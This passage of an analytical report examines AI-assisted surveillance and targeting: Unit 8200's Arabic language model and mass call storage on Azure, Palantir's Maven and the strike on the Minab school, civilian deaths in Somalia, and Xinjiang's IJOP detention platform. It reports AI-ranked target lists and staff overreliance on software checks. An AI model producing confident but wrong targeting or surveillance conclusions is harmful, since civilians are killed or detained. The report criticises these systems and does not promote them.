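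Word error rate also treats every word as equally important. One mistake in a 200-word call gives a rate of 0.5%, whether the software got a greeting wrong or turned a payment into part of a grenade launcher. The rate does not measure translation, so the "payment" call could have had a perfect Arabic transcript and still produced the same false evidence.

A more useful test would take a random sample of the calls that the software had marked as incriminating. Arabic speakers would listen to the recordings, without seeing the translations, and write down what was said. The share of these calls that turned out to be innocent would be the false discovery rate. The army could run this test on any calls whose recordings it has kept.

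### Unit 8200's language model

In March 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, an investigation with Local Call and The Guardian, reported that Unit 8200 was building a large language model. Such a program learns from huge amounts of text to generate, translate and summarise language. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the project existed.

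Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an officer who presented himself as the project's leader, had already discussed it at a conference in Tel Aviv in 2024. He said the army set up a team after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, hoping that AI agents would read all of Israel's intelligence every five minutes and "predict who the next terrorist will be". OpenAI refused to give the unit direct access to its model or let the unit run it on an offline system of its own, but the army later bought access to OpenAI's models through Azure.

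Sayedoff said existing models could process only standard Arabic, the language of news and official documents, and not the dialects people speak, so the unit needed its own training data. He said it had tried to collect all the Arabic data the state had ever had. One source put the total at 100 billion words, which came partly from surveillance. After 7 October 2023 the army also gained reservists who worked on language models at technology companies.

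Ordinary calls were useful for training even when they had no intelligence value, because a model learns the dialect from them. One source gave the example of someone telling a friend to come outside because he is waiting by the school. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected that the army was taking highly personal information from people not suspected of any crime to train a tool that might later help establish suspicion.

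The sources expected the model to be most useful for answering questions about specific people. Ori Goshen co-founded the Israeli company AI21 Labs, some of whose employees worked on the project as reservists. He said an officer could ask a chatbot whether two people had ever met. The answer might depend on details scattered across many calls, which a keyword search would miss. He also warned that such models often give answers that make no sense.

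A plausible wrong answer is more dangerous than a nonsensical one because it is harder to spot. For example, a chatbot might return the answer that two men met in March when one of them was only talking about someone with the same name. A keyword search returns passages that an officer still has to read, whereas a chatbot can return a conclusion. An officer can check the answer if it links to the original recordings, but he needs time and must either know Arabic or trust the translation.

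The model was still in training in the second half of 2024. The investigation could not establish whether the army had since deployed it, or exactly how it would be used. The unit's smaller models were already transcribing, translating and classifying Palestinian conversations. Two sources said these models let the army find people who expressed anger at the occupation or a desire to attack soldiers or settlers. Another source described a model that looks for words indicating "troublemaking", and said the army had used language models to predict who might throw stones at soldiers during raids.

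The Associated Press reported that the army had also described using AI to analyse the emotional tone of communications. Experts have found that this technique can miss slang and nuance, so it may misread anger. Even when the software identifies anger correctly, anger is weak evidence of a plan.

The smaller models also let commanders in the West Bank read raw intelligence, including calls, in Hebrew and choose people to arrest, without knowing Arabic or waiting for Unit 8200's language centres. This saves time but removes the linguist who might have noticed a joke or a double meaning. The rule about review by an Arabic-speaking officer should catch some of the resulting mistakes for air-strike targets. It is unclear whether officers apply it before every arrest.

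Intelligence sources told +972 that the number of arrests the tools made possible may be a more pressing problem in the West Bank than the tools' accuracy. Several said a vague suspicion is often enough for administrative detention, in which the army holds a person for an extendable six months without charge or trial, on undisclosed evidence. One said that sometimes a division commander simply "wants 100 arrests per month in his area". Even perfect translation would not prevent such arrests. The military replied that it uses technological tools in a rigorous process led by professionals.

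### Palestinian calls on Microsoft's cloud

An intelligence service can search old conversations only if it has stored them. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, an August 2025 investigation with the same partners, reported that Unit 8200 had moved recordings of millions of Palestinian calls to Microsoft's Azure cloud. It relied on 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and on internal Microsoft documents leaked to The Guardian. Azure let the unit store the calls of millions of people, up from the tens of thousands it considered suspects. Several sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour". If each call lasted two minutes, listening to them all as they came in would take more than 33,000 people at any given moment.

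The documents suggested that by July 2025 Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio. It was unclear from the documents how much of this data belonged to Unit 8200.

Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal air strikes in Gaza, and that the recordings were often a basis for arrests in the West Bank. Several insisted that the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. One officer said it was reassuring that the system would pick up someone saying he wanted to become a martyr. Another, who had recently served in the West Bank, said that when the army wanted to arrest someone and lacked a good reason, it would "find the excuse" in the stored calls.

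Keeping everything makes such an excuse easier to find, even without bad faith. If one innocent call in 10,000 looks incriminating after machine translation, a man who makes ten calls a day would have about a 31% chance of at least one such call in a year, and about 67% over three years. An officer who already suspects him may search his whole history and take that one call as confirmation.

Microsoft and the Israeli military disputed the reporting. Microsoft said that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians. The military denied that Microsoft was helping or had helped it store or process data. On 15 August 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling and noted that its standard terms of service prohibited storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians.

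Microsoft's president told employees on 25 September that the company had disabled some services, including cloud storage and AI, for a unit within Israel's defence ministry (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). According to TRT World's *Microsoft disables Israeli defence ministry's use of its cloud, AI services*, the review had found evidence for parts of The Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. This finding is hard to reconcile with the military's denial.

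The unit may have kept its recordings despite the decision. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief*, the Guardian later reported that the data appeared to have left the Netherlands after the investigation came out, and the newspaper's sources said Unit 8200 planned to move it to Amazon's cloud. In May 2026 the Israeli newspaper Globes reported that the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, was leaving after an internal investigation. That investigation considered, among other things, whether the subsidiary had been open enough with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems.

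Covington & Burling's review ended in June 2026 with the same findings as in September. Microsoft promised stricter checks before it signs contracts with security agencies and a new anonymous channel for reporting concerns. But The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) reports that neither the company nor the law firm had looked at the military's data. They used only Microsoft's own business records, a restriction the company said was necessary to protect customer privacy. The review therefore could not establish what was on the recordings or whether the software had translated them correctly.

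## The Maven Smart System and the strike on the school at Minab

The US military's main software for finding and ranking targets is the Maven Smart System, which the American data company Palantir supplies. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American forces used Maven in a campaign that hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. One of them was a primary school in the southern town of Minab. A US database still listed the building as a facility of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

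Most of what is known about the decision comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, CNN and American newspapers. The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its report.

### What Maven combines

Maven began in 2017 as Project Maven, a Pentagon program that applied computer vision (software that recognises objects in images) to drone footage. Google was its first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests over the company's role in AI targeting, and Palantir took over. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm from air strikes, describes two main elements. Algorithms trained on drone and satellite imagery mark vehicles and other objects in new footage. Palantir's platform then shows these detections on one screen alongside other military information, such as radar tracks, signals intelligence and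 written reports. The platform can combine more than 150 data sources, according to *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*, an account of the Minab strike by the Slovenian news site 24ur.

Suppose a drone films three trucks outside a warehouse. The vision software marks the trucks, and the platform brings up an intercepted call from the same street and an old report that describes the warehouse as an arms depot. Only the report mentions weapons. Trucks park outside most warehouses, and the call may have come from anyone nearby. Yet the planner sees a possible target with three sources behind it, and the software helps rank it against others.

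The version of Maven that the military used against Iran included Claude, a language model from Anthropic that can summarise written intelligence. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The published accounts don't make clear whether Claude found new targets or mostly ranked sites already in military databases.

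Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a book about the program, puts Maven's capacity at 1,000 targets a day, or 5,000 with language models. Both figures count targets regardless of whether the intelligence behind them is right. If each of 5,000 daily targets took an hour to check, the military would need 625 people working eight-hour days. Summaries written by a language model can save some of that time, but if the underlying report mistakes a school for a naval base, an accurate summary will repeat the error.

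### Recognising a vehicle and recognising an enemy

The published accuracy figures for Maven are old and concern its computer vision. Manson's book says that the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of an article in The Intercept. In 2024, Manson reported for Bloomberg that human analysts recognised objects correctly 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time and less than 30% in bad conditions.

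No newer figures appear to be public. Computer vision has improved a lot since then, so these numbers are a poor guide to the system the military used in 2026. A single accuracy percentage also combines misses with false positives. An army may lose soldiers if it misses a tank, or kill a farmer if it mistakes a tractor for one.

Even a correct detection can lead to a wrongful death, as a strike in Syria in October 2019 seems to show. US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, were driving Barakat, a 35-year-old farm labourer, home from their work at an olive press. Maven's software detected the car, which the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the car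 and killed both friends. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

Shabibi cites Manson's book for Maven's part in the attack and an NPR interview for the survivor's account. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

If this account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road. It could not identify the people inside. The commander may have had other reasons to fear the car, such as a warning that fighters were on their way to the compound, but none is public. Without Maven, the military might never have noticed the car, and the three men might have driven past. With a more sensitive detector, a commander has to make decisions about more objects, often with little time to find out what they are.

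### How a school stayed on the target list

The military had known about the building at Minab for years, so nobody needed computer vision to find it. It was once part of a Revolutionary Guards naval base. Satellite images from 2013 show it inside the base, and by 2016 it was partitioned off, according to a New York Times review cited by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo* reports that by 2018 commercial images showed brightly coloured walls, a football pitch and lines on the ground where pupils assembled. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

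An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the database.

The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies. The problem was already known from Syria, where target data in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

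The New York Times reported that the images used for the strike were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, after the pitch and the painted walls had appeared, so the age of the images alone may not explain the mistake. The images may already have shown a school, in which case someone checking whether the building was still military would have seen it.

CNN reported that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Cohen's July 2026 CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites two unnamed sources who said that the commanders did this for "expediency" and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

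A record flagged as old may still be correct, but a commander with hundreds of such warnings could have those sites checked first. If 200 of 1,000 targets had carried a warning and a fresh look at each took an hour, 25 analysts could have finished in one eight-hour day. The actual number of warnings is not public.

### A thousand targets in a few days

*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation republished by the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest account of the preparations. Bloomberg interviewed officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation and more than two dozen other people. They described smaller errors that accumulated, rather than one catastrophic decision. In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, which left planners much less time to finalize their targets.

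The collapse of diplomatic talks shortly before the attack had left staff even less time, according to The New Indian Express. They had to reassess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets in a few days, when they had previously had weeks or months. Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven*, a German account of Bloomberg's findings, reports that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from several hours to a few minutes.

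Faster preparation can leave more time for checking, but only if commanders use the saved time that way. Here they had a deadline and a very long list. Even if 99 in 100 of the database's entries had been correct, a list of 1,000 sites would have contained about ten mistakes. Nobody has published an error rate for the real list, and it can't be calculated from one known mistake.

The strike went through human review. About three dozen people took part in the decision before the first missile launched, including intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, target planners, lawyers and commanders. Lawyers considered whether the target was lawful, and specialists estimated the likely harm to civilians. The responsible commander had to decide whether there was enough intelligence and whether the precautions for civilians were adequate. According to the internal investigation, the answer to both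 was yes.

But these people did not all check independently whether the building was still military. The investigators found that people at every stage were highly confident in its classification. That confidence made each later check much weaker. A lawyer who believes a building is a naval facility will ask whether the Revolutionary Guards are a lawful target, and a specialist who believes the same will estimate how many civilians are nearby without counting the children inside.

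Suppose each of 36 people had a one-in-ten chance of noticing the school, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would notice it would be about 98%. But if all 36 relied only on the same database entry, the extra reviewers would add almost nothing.

The high confidence is hard to reconcile with CNN's report of warnings about old data. The senior commanders who bypassed the warnings may not have passed them on, so that people later in the process saw only an approved classification. Or so many records may have carried a warning that staff had stopped paying attention. The published accounts do not show whether either explanation is correct.

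US targeting doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip this step on the first day of a new campaign, The Decoder reports. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, reviewed its targets before the attack, but it is unclear whether it used target vetting.

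The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams could have looked at the site without assuming from the start that it was a good target. They study who lives and works around a target and suggest less risky ways to attack it. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one, according to Berliner Zeitung. No member of the team reviewed Minab, which officials attributed partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of planning. Its review was not compulsory but had become routine in recent years.

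Bloomberg left open whether the team would have prevented the strike. A specialist who relied on the same database entry might have made the same mistake. But the team's job was to look for civilians, and in this case a web search could have found them.

### The strike and the dead

The missiles struck during the school day. Between 170 and 264 pupils were in the building, according to *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the attack. It describes three missiles hitting the compound in rapid succession, but Bloomberg later reported two Tomahawk cruise missiles, citing officials from the investigation.

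The death tolls differ as well. Bloomberg counted more than 150 people killed, including at least 123 children. Investigators appointed by the UN Human Rights Council also gave a total of more than 150, including about 120 children. Just Security reported at least 165 pupils, teachers and parents killed. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, for a total of 182.

*Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports the most detailed count, which Minab's prosecutor published in early April. The total of 156 comprised 120 pupils, 26 teachers, one teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a school bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. The prosecutor listed 73 boys and 47 girls, although several accounts describe a girls' school. His figure for children is close to those of Bloomberg and the UN investigators, so a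 number around 120 is more likely than the state media's 168.

### The dispute over the cause

Officials began to blame human error soon after the strike. In March, people familiar with the incident told The Washington Post (2026) that it was probably due to an intelligence error. Officials gave The New York Times the same explanation, calling it "human error in wartime" and unlikely to be the result of new technology. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited unnamed sources to report that human analysts had overlooked changes in satellite images and public information about the school, a mistake AI would have been unlikely to make. According to Reuters, even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

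This explanation fits the origin of the error. People had entered the building in the database as a military site and failed to correct it. The wrong label was years older than the campaign, and a staff without AI could have copied it onto a target list.

The officials who described the internal investigation to Bloomberg listed overreliance on AI as a cause, alongside the outdated intelligence, the rush and the cuts to civilian-harm staff. Some Central Command personnel had apparently expected Maven to flag old or contradictory information. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this.

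This goes beyond the usual automation bias. Staff seem to have relied on the software to flag bad data, and to have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the data was sound. That is especially risky if the software can't flag bad data. An analyst who believes Maven has already checked a record will probably move on to the next of 1,000 targets, when they might have checked it themselves had they known nobody else had.

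Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for contradictions or reasons not to attack. The additions suggest that such a check was technically possible, but they don't prove that the earlier version malfunctioned, since software can work as designed and still lack a check that its users need.

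It also weakens Semafor's argument. An AI system assigned to compare each target with public maps and recent images might well have found the school. The military used AI in the targeting process at Minab, and the school still reached the final list. Whether AI prevents such mistakes depends on whether someone gives it that task, connects it to the right data and makes sure staff act on its warnings.

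No published evidence shows that AI chose the school. The strongest suggestion that it did comes from the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, which says the school was added to an "AI-generated target list" without adequate human supervision, but also calls AI's role in the strike unclear. In Bloomberg's more detailed reconstruction, the site was already classified as a Revolutionary Guards facility when it was entered into Maven with other possible targets, and it ended up among those recommended for the first day. Maven may therefore have affected when the military attacked the site or how high it ranked on the list, but it did not produce the false belief that the site was military.

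Maven's involvement alone is also weak evidence that it caused the mistake. Brian Hudson, in an opinion piece for Foreign Policy in Focus, writes that the system supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. If that is right, the military used it for accurate strikes as well as mistaken ones. Measuring its effect would require knowing how many wrong targets staff would have approved without it. They might have made the same mistake at Minab, or they might have produced a shorter list and spent longer on each site, or postponed the less urgent ones.

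The explanations therefore conflict less than they appear to in the headlines. The database was wrong because people had not maintained it, and nobody caught the error because people were working quickly and trusted the software's checks and one another's. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, held commanders responsible, telling the Los Angeles Times there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. But he also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. Such a shortage gives a military a strong reason to rely on software.

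The error at Minab was outdated data about a place. It did not involve misreading a phone record, as the Americans very probably did in Takhar, or an algorithm wrongly scoring a person as a militant, as Lavender reportedly did in Gaza. That made it much easier to catch. An analyst may never be able to confirm that someone belongs to an armed group, because membership is secret, but a school has a playground, a website and a hundred or more children who arrive every morning. The Decoder describes a proposal for software to compare targets with services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This could catch another error like the one at Minab, but it would do little to protect a man who is wrongly flagged because he borrowed his cousin's phone.

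### The unpublished investigation

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours of the strike that the United States was responsible, officials told Bloomberg. A preliminary inquiry had reached the same conclusion by early March. People briefed on the inquiry said it was still unclear why planners had used outdated information and who had failed to verify it, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report reprinted by the Oman Observer. President Trump blamed Iran at one point. In July he said he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

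The military normally assesses a strike in three stages. The first two, which mainly establish what the weapon hit and how much damage it did, were complete within a week. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), examine all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Three sources told Cohen that commanders had not ordered the third stage by early July, an omission Cohen called unprecedented for such a prominent strike. The sources also said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the internal investigation had learned from interviews, although those findings could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes on Iran avoid mistakes.

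A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying the internal investigation was meant to replace the third stage because the incident clearly needed a thorough inquiry by someone outside the agencies involved. He said Central Command received the findings in April and then needed more time because the failures went back years. Another CNN source said both reviews could have gone ahead at the same time, and that leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a third-stage analysis by the DIA contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The agency's director later lost his job.

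In October 2026 Hegseth's advisers told some Pentagon personnel that the department would not publish the report before the midterm elections on 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still under way, although others had described it as all but complete for months. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. By early December there was still no news of the report's release.

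The UN investigators published their findings in September. They concluded that the school was clearly recognisable as civilian, found no sign of military use, and saw reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. They considered the failure to update the information and verify the target to be more than negligence. The US government rejects this assessment. The investigators' conclusion is not a court ruling, and the internal report contains evidence that could support or weaken it, such as who saw the warnings about old data and what they did next.

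### Somalia before and after Maven

One strike cannot show whether Maven makes American targeting more or less dangerous for civilians overall. In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published the first attempt to answer this with data from a longer campaign. According to Manson, Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia where US special forces were fighting al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group. The investigation compared Airwars' records from the two years before Maven's arrival with those from the two years after. The table uses figures from the Intercept article as given in Bot Mutiny, and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

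| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The minimum number of civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were many more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore reflect the larger number of strikes, and 19 reflect the higher toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about nine in 64 to at least 31 in 153, but with numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

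Maven could have increased the number of strikes, since its purpose was to find more targets and speed up attacks on them. But shortly before Maven arrived, Trump had also designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, the military had needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The administration loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and made greater use of private contractors. Each of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the danger of each one, even without Maven.

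In The Intercept's version of *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) writes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that conclusion, but they do not show that Maven increased harm. Maven may even have prevented some deaths that the looser rules would otherwise have caused. A better test would compare Somalia with a place where the rules changed in the same way but Maven was not used. Shabibi also writes that it is almost impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

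The early accuracy figures do not settle the question either. The Intercept does not claim that the rates below 30% came from Somalia, and Maven may have worked better there than in unfamiliar terrain because its developers first trained it on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country. The program's attitude to risk is more worrying. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, and Manson writes that the operational risks of "messing up" were lower there.

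The death counts are disputed too. Airwars records strikes that others attribute to US forces, and its figures are minimums. By February 2020, US Africa Command, which runs American operations in the region, had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of attacks, a woman and a child killed in an airstrike near El Buur in April 2018. But The Intercept (2020) reported that the command's internal documents listed seven reports of attacks that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019. By the official count, civilian deaths rose from zero to two after Maven arrived, which is too few to analyse.

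The US military may not have the records it would need to compare the civilian toll of strikes that used AI with the toll of those that did not. In 2024 a US official said publicly that American forces were using computer vision to identify possible threats for strikes, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, a copy of an article in The Independent. Late that year the military accepted that one of its strikes in Iraq had "more likely than not" killed two civilians. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had played a part, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes.

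## Xinjiang: phone data used to choose people for detention

From late 2016, the authorities in Xinjiang, a region in far western China, used a computer system to pick out residents for investigation and often detention. About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in the region. At the height of the campaign, the authorities held an estimated one million people without trial in "political education" camps.

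The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) combined phone, location and checkpoint records and sent officers the names of people to question. More of its rules are public than those of Lavender or Maven, because outsiders obtained a copy of the officers' app, internal Communist Party bulletins and a list of detainees. Most of this material dates from 2017 and 2018.

### From a checkpoint to an officer's phone

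Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) gives the fullest account of the rules. The organisation obtained the app in early 2018, and Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered it. They did not log in or connect to the police servers, so they could see the app's instructions to officers but not how the central system analysed its data.

The platform drew on cameras, some with facial recognition, and on "wifi sniffers" that recorded the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. Checkpoints scanned identity cards, and some had "data doors" that collected the identifying numbers of people's phones without their knowledge as they walked through. Drivers had to swipe an identity card to buy petrol, so the platform could compare the buyer with the car's registered owner. The platform also received records of electricity use and parcel deliveries.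 The authorities linked all this to each person's national identity number.

When something looked irregular, the platform sent an "investigative mission" to an officer's phone. The officer questioned the person or their relatives, chose an explanation from a menu, and recorded whether the person seemed suspicious and needed further investigation. The explanations for unusual electricity use included renovation, new appliances and being a farmer. The code contained three possible instructions for people recognised at a checkpoint: collect information, hold for interrogation or arrest immediately.

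The app listed 36 types of people for special attention. They included unofficial imams, people who had stopped using a smartphone, people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm", and people who seldom used their front door. It also treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, among them WhatsApp, Viber and many virtual private networks. Someone could also be investigated because a relative had a new phone number.

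Much of this seems to have relied on simple conditional rules, such as "if the driver is not the registered owner, investigate". Unlike SKYNET and Lavender, which learned from examples of known members, such rules need no examples. They can still go wrong if the records are inaccurate, or if the behaviour they flag has little to do with the danger the police claim to be looking for.

Officials also rated people as high, medium or low risk, often on a 100-point scale, according to *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation. They deducted points for growing a beard, being aged 15 to 55, or being Uyghur. It is unclear how these scores fitted with the app's rules. Kang attributes the platform's software to Landasoft, while Human Rights Watch identified a subsidiary of the state-owned military contractor CETC as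 its supplier.

### One week in June 2017

The best figures on what happened to flagged people come from the Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017). This confidential briefing is one of the China Cables, leaked documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published with 17 media partners. James Mulvenon, an expert in authenticating classified Chinese documents, called the documents "very authentic".

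From 19 to 25 June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" to officials in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang. The shares in the table are calculated from the bulletin's totals.

| Outcome after officials checked | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
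| Criminally detained | 706 | 2.9% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 1.7% |

"Education and training" meant the camps. The bulletin's text gives no figure for people officials cleared. If the categories do not overlap and all 419 people in the last row went free, officials rejected at most 1.7% of the people the platform flagged. Excluding those they could not yet detain raises this to 2.2%. Both percentages are approximate because the numbers for the four prefectures in the English translation add up to 24,612, not 24,412.

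The Irish Times' *China Cables* concluded that the authorities thought almost everyone flagged should be detained or interned. The figures fit that conclusion, although nearly a quarter of those flagged were still free when officials compiled the data.

The bulletin lists six problems officials had verifying the names. Some people had moved away, some phones were not registered in their users' real names, and some people were using identity documents that belonged to others, including the dead. The bulletin also describes public officials and university students as "difficult to handle". Such discrepancies would make a cautious investigator doubt the record, but the bulletin calls people who are difficult to check "risks within risks" and orders officials to find them. Zhu Hailun, then Xinjiang's top security official, added a handwritten note telling the prefectures to intensify their examinations.

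The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2017), a second briefing dated 29 June 2017, concerns Zapya, an app for sharing files between phones. The platform had screened 1,869,310 Uyghur users of the app and singled out 40,557 (about 2.2%) who also had "harmful" tags. The stated targets were people who had used Zapya to spread violent terrorist recordings, but many of the tags were for other things, such as being an unauthorised imam or having a connection to one. The breakdown lists 3,925 unauthorised imams and 32 people who had joined terrorist organisations.

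Officials had three days to report on these people. They were to prosecute terrorism suspects and put anyone they could not yet clear of suspicion into "concentrated training". This reversed the usual purpose of review, because if an officer ran out of time or could not decide, the person was to go to a camp.

### The Aksu list

The bulletins contain totals but not the reasons for individual detentions. To find those reasons, Human Rights Watch (2020) analysed a leaked spreadsheet titled "List of IJOP Trainees", which covers more than 2,000 detainees from part of Aksu prefecture. Radio Free Asia had received it from an anonymous source in late 2018. Uyghurs abroad identified 18 people on the list as immediate family members, and two experts on Xinjiang judged the list authentic.

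A woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T was on the list because the platform had flagged her for "links to sensitive countries". Her entry recorded four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, with their length in seconds. When the organisation rang the number, Ms. T's sister answered. She said that around the time of the detention, the police had questioned Ms. T about having a sister who lived abroad.

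Other people were on the list for studying the Quran without permission, travelling to another part of Xinjiang or repeatedly switching off their phones. The authorities gave "terrorism" or "extremism" as the reason for detaining just over 200 people (about 10% of the detentions). About one in five of these people had allegedly downloaded or shared forbidden material. The rest were related to someone accused of doing so, or to someone detained for terrorism or extremism. On the list, nobody in this group was accused of committing, plotting or supporting violence.

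Each reason is only a sentence or two long, so officials may have had evidence that they left out. But if they had suspected Ms. T of planning an attack, they would probably have recorded that instead of four calls from her sister. A more serious limitation is that the list includes only people the authorities detained, so it doesn't show how many others the platform flagged and officials released.

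### Searching 1.2 million phones

Human Rights Watch (2023) had better data on Jingwang Weishi, an app that police in Urumqi, the regional capital, forced residents to install. The app searched phones for files on a police list of about 50,000 videos, sound recordings and pictures that the authorities considered violent or terrorist. Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, it made nearly 11 million searches of 1.2 million phones. It found about 11,000 matches with just over 1,000 different files. The matches were on some 1,400 phones, or about one in every 860 searched.

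The app compared MD5 hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Two different files practically never share a hash by accident, so a match is strong evidence that the phone held that exact file. The method is much more likely to miss a file than to match the wrong one, because even a slightly edited copy has a different hash.

The police list included videos of beheadings and torture, but also readings of the Quran, wedding songs, a documentary about the Tiananmen Square massacre, and two episodes of a popular Chinese travel show that mentioned the war in Syria. The results differ greatly depending on whether one counts files or phones.

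| Type of material | Share of the matched files | Share of the flagged phones |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary religious material | 57% | 12% |
| Violent or gruesome content | nearly 9% | nearly 42% |
| Calls for violence | 4% | 4% |
| Unidentified | 28% | 48% |

The shares of phones add up to more than 100% because one phone could contain several types of file. The best-known figure, 57%, is the share of files that were ordinary religious material, not the share of flagged people who had them. One person with recordings of every chapter of the Quran would add 114 files to the first column but only one phone to the second. Far more phones had violent or gruesome material, which makes the search look better at finding what the police said they wanted.

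But many people watch gruesome videos without planning to hurt anyone, and some of these videos showed the crimes of Mexican drug cartels. About 56 of the 1.2 million phones contained files that called for violence. The true number could be higher, since Human Rights Watch classified the files from their names and police labels and could not identify the material on almost half the flagged phones. The data also does not show what happened to the phones' owners.

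A former detainee told Human Rights Watch that a 60-year-old cellmate had been sentenced to six years in prison for sending his daughter a recording of an Islamic religious teaching. The detainee said the daughter received three years for passing it to a friend.

### A wrong flag and a wrong criterion

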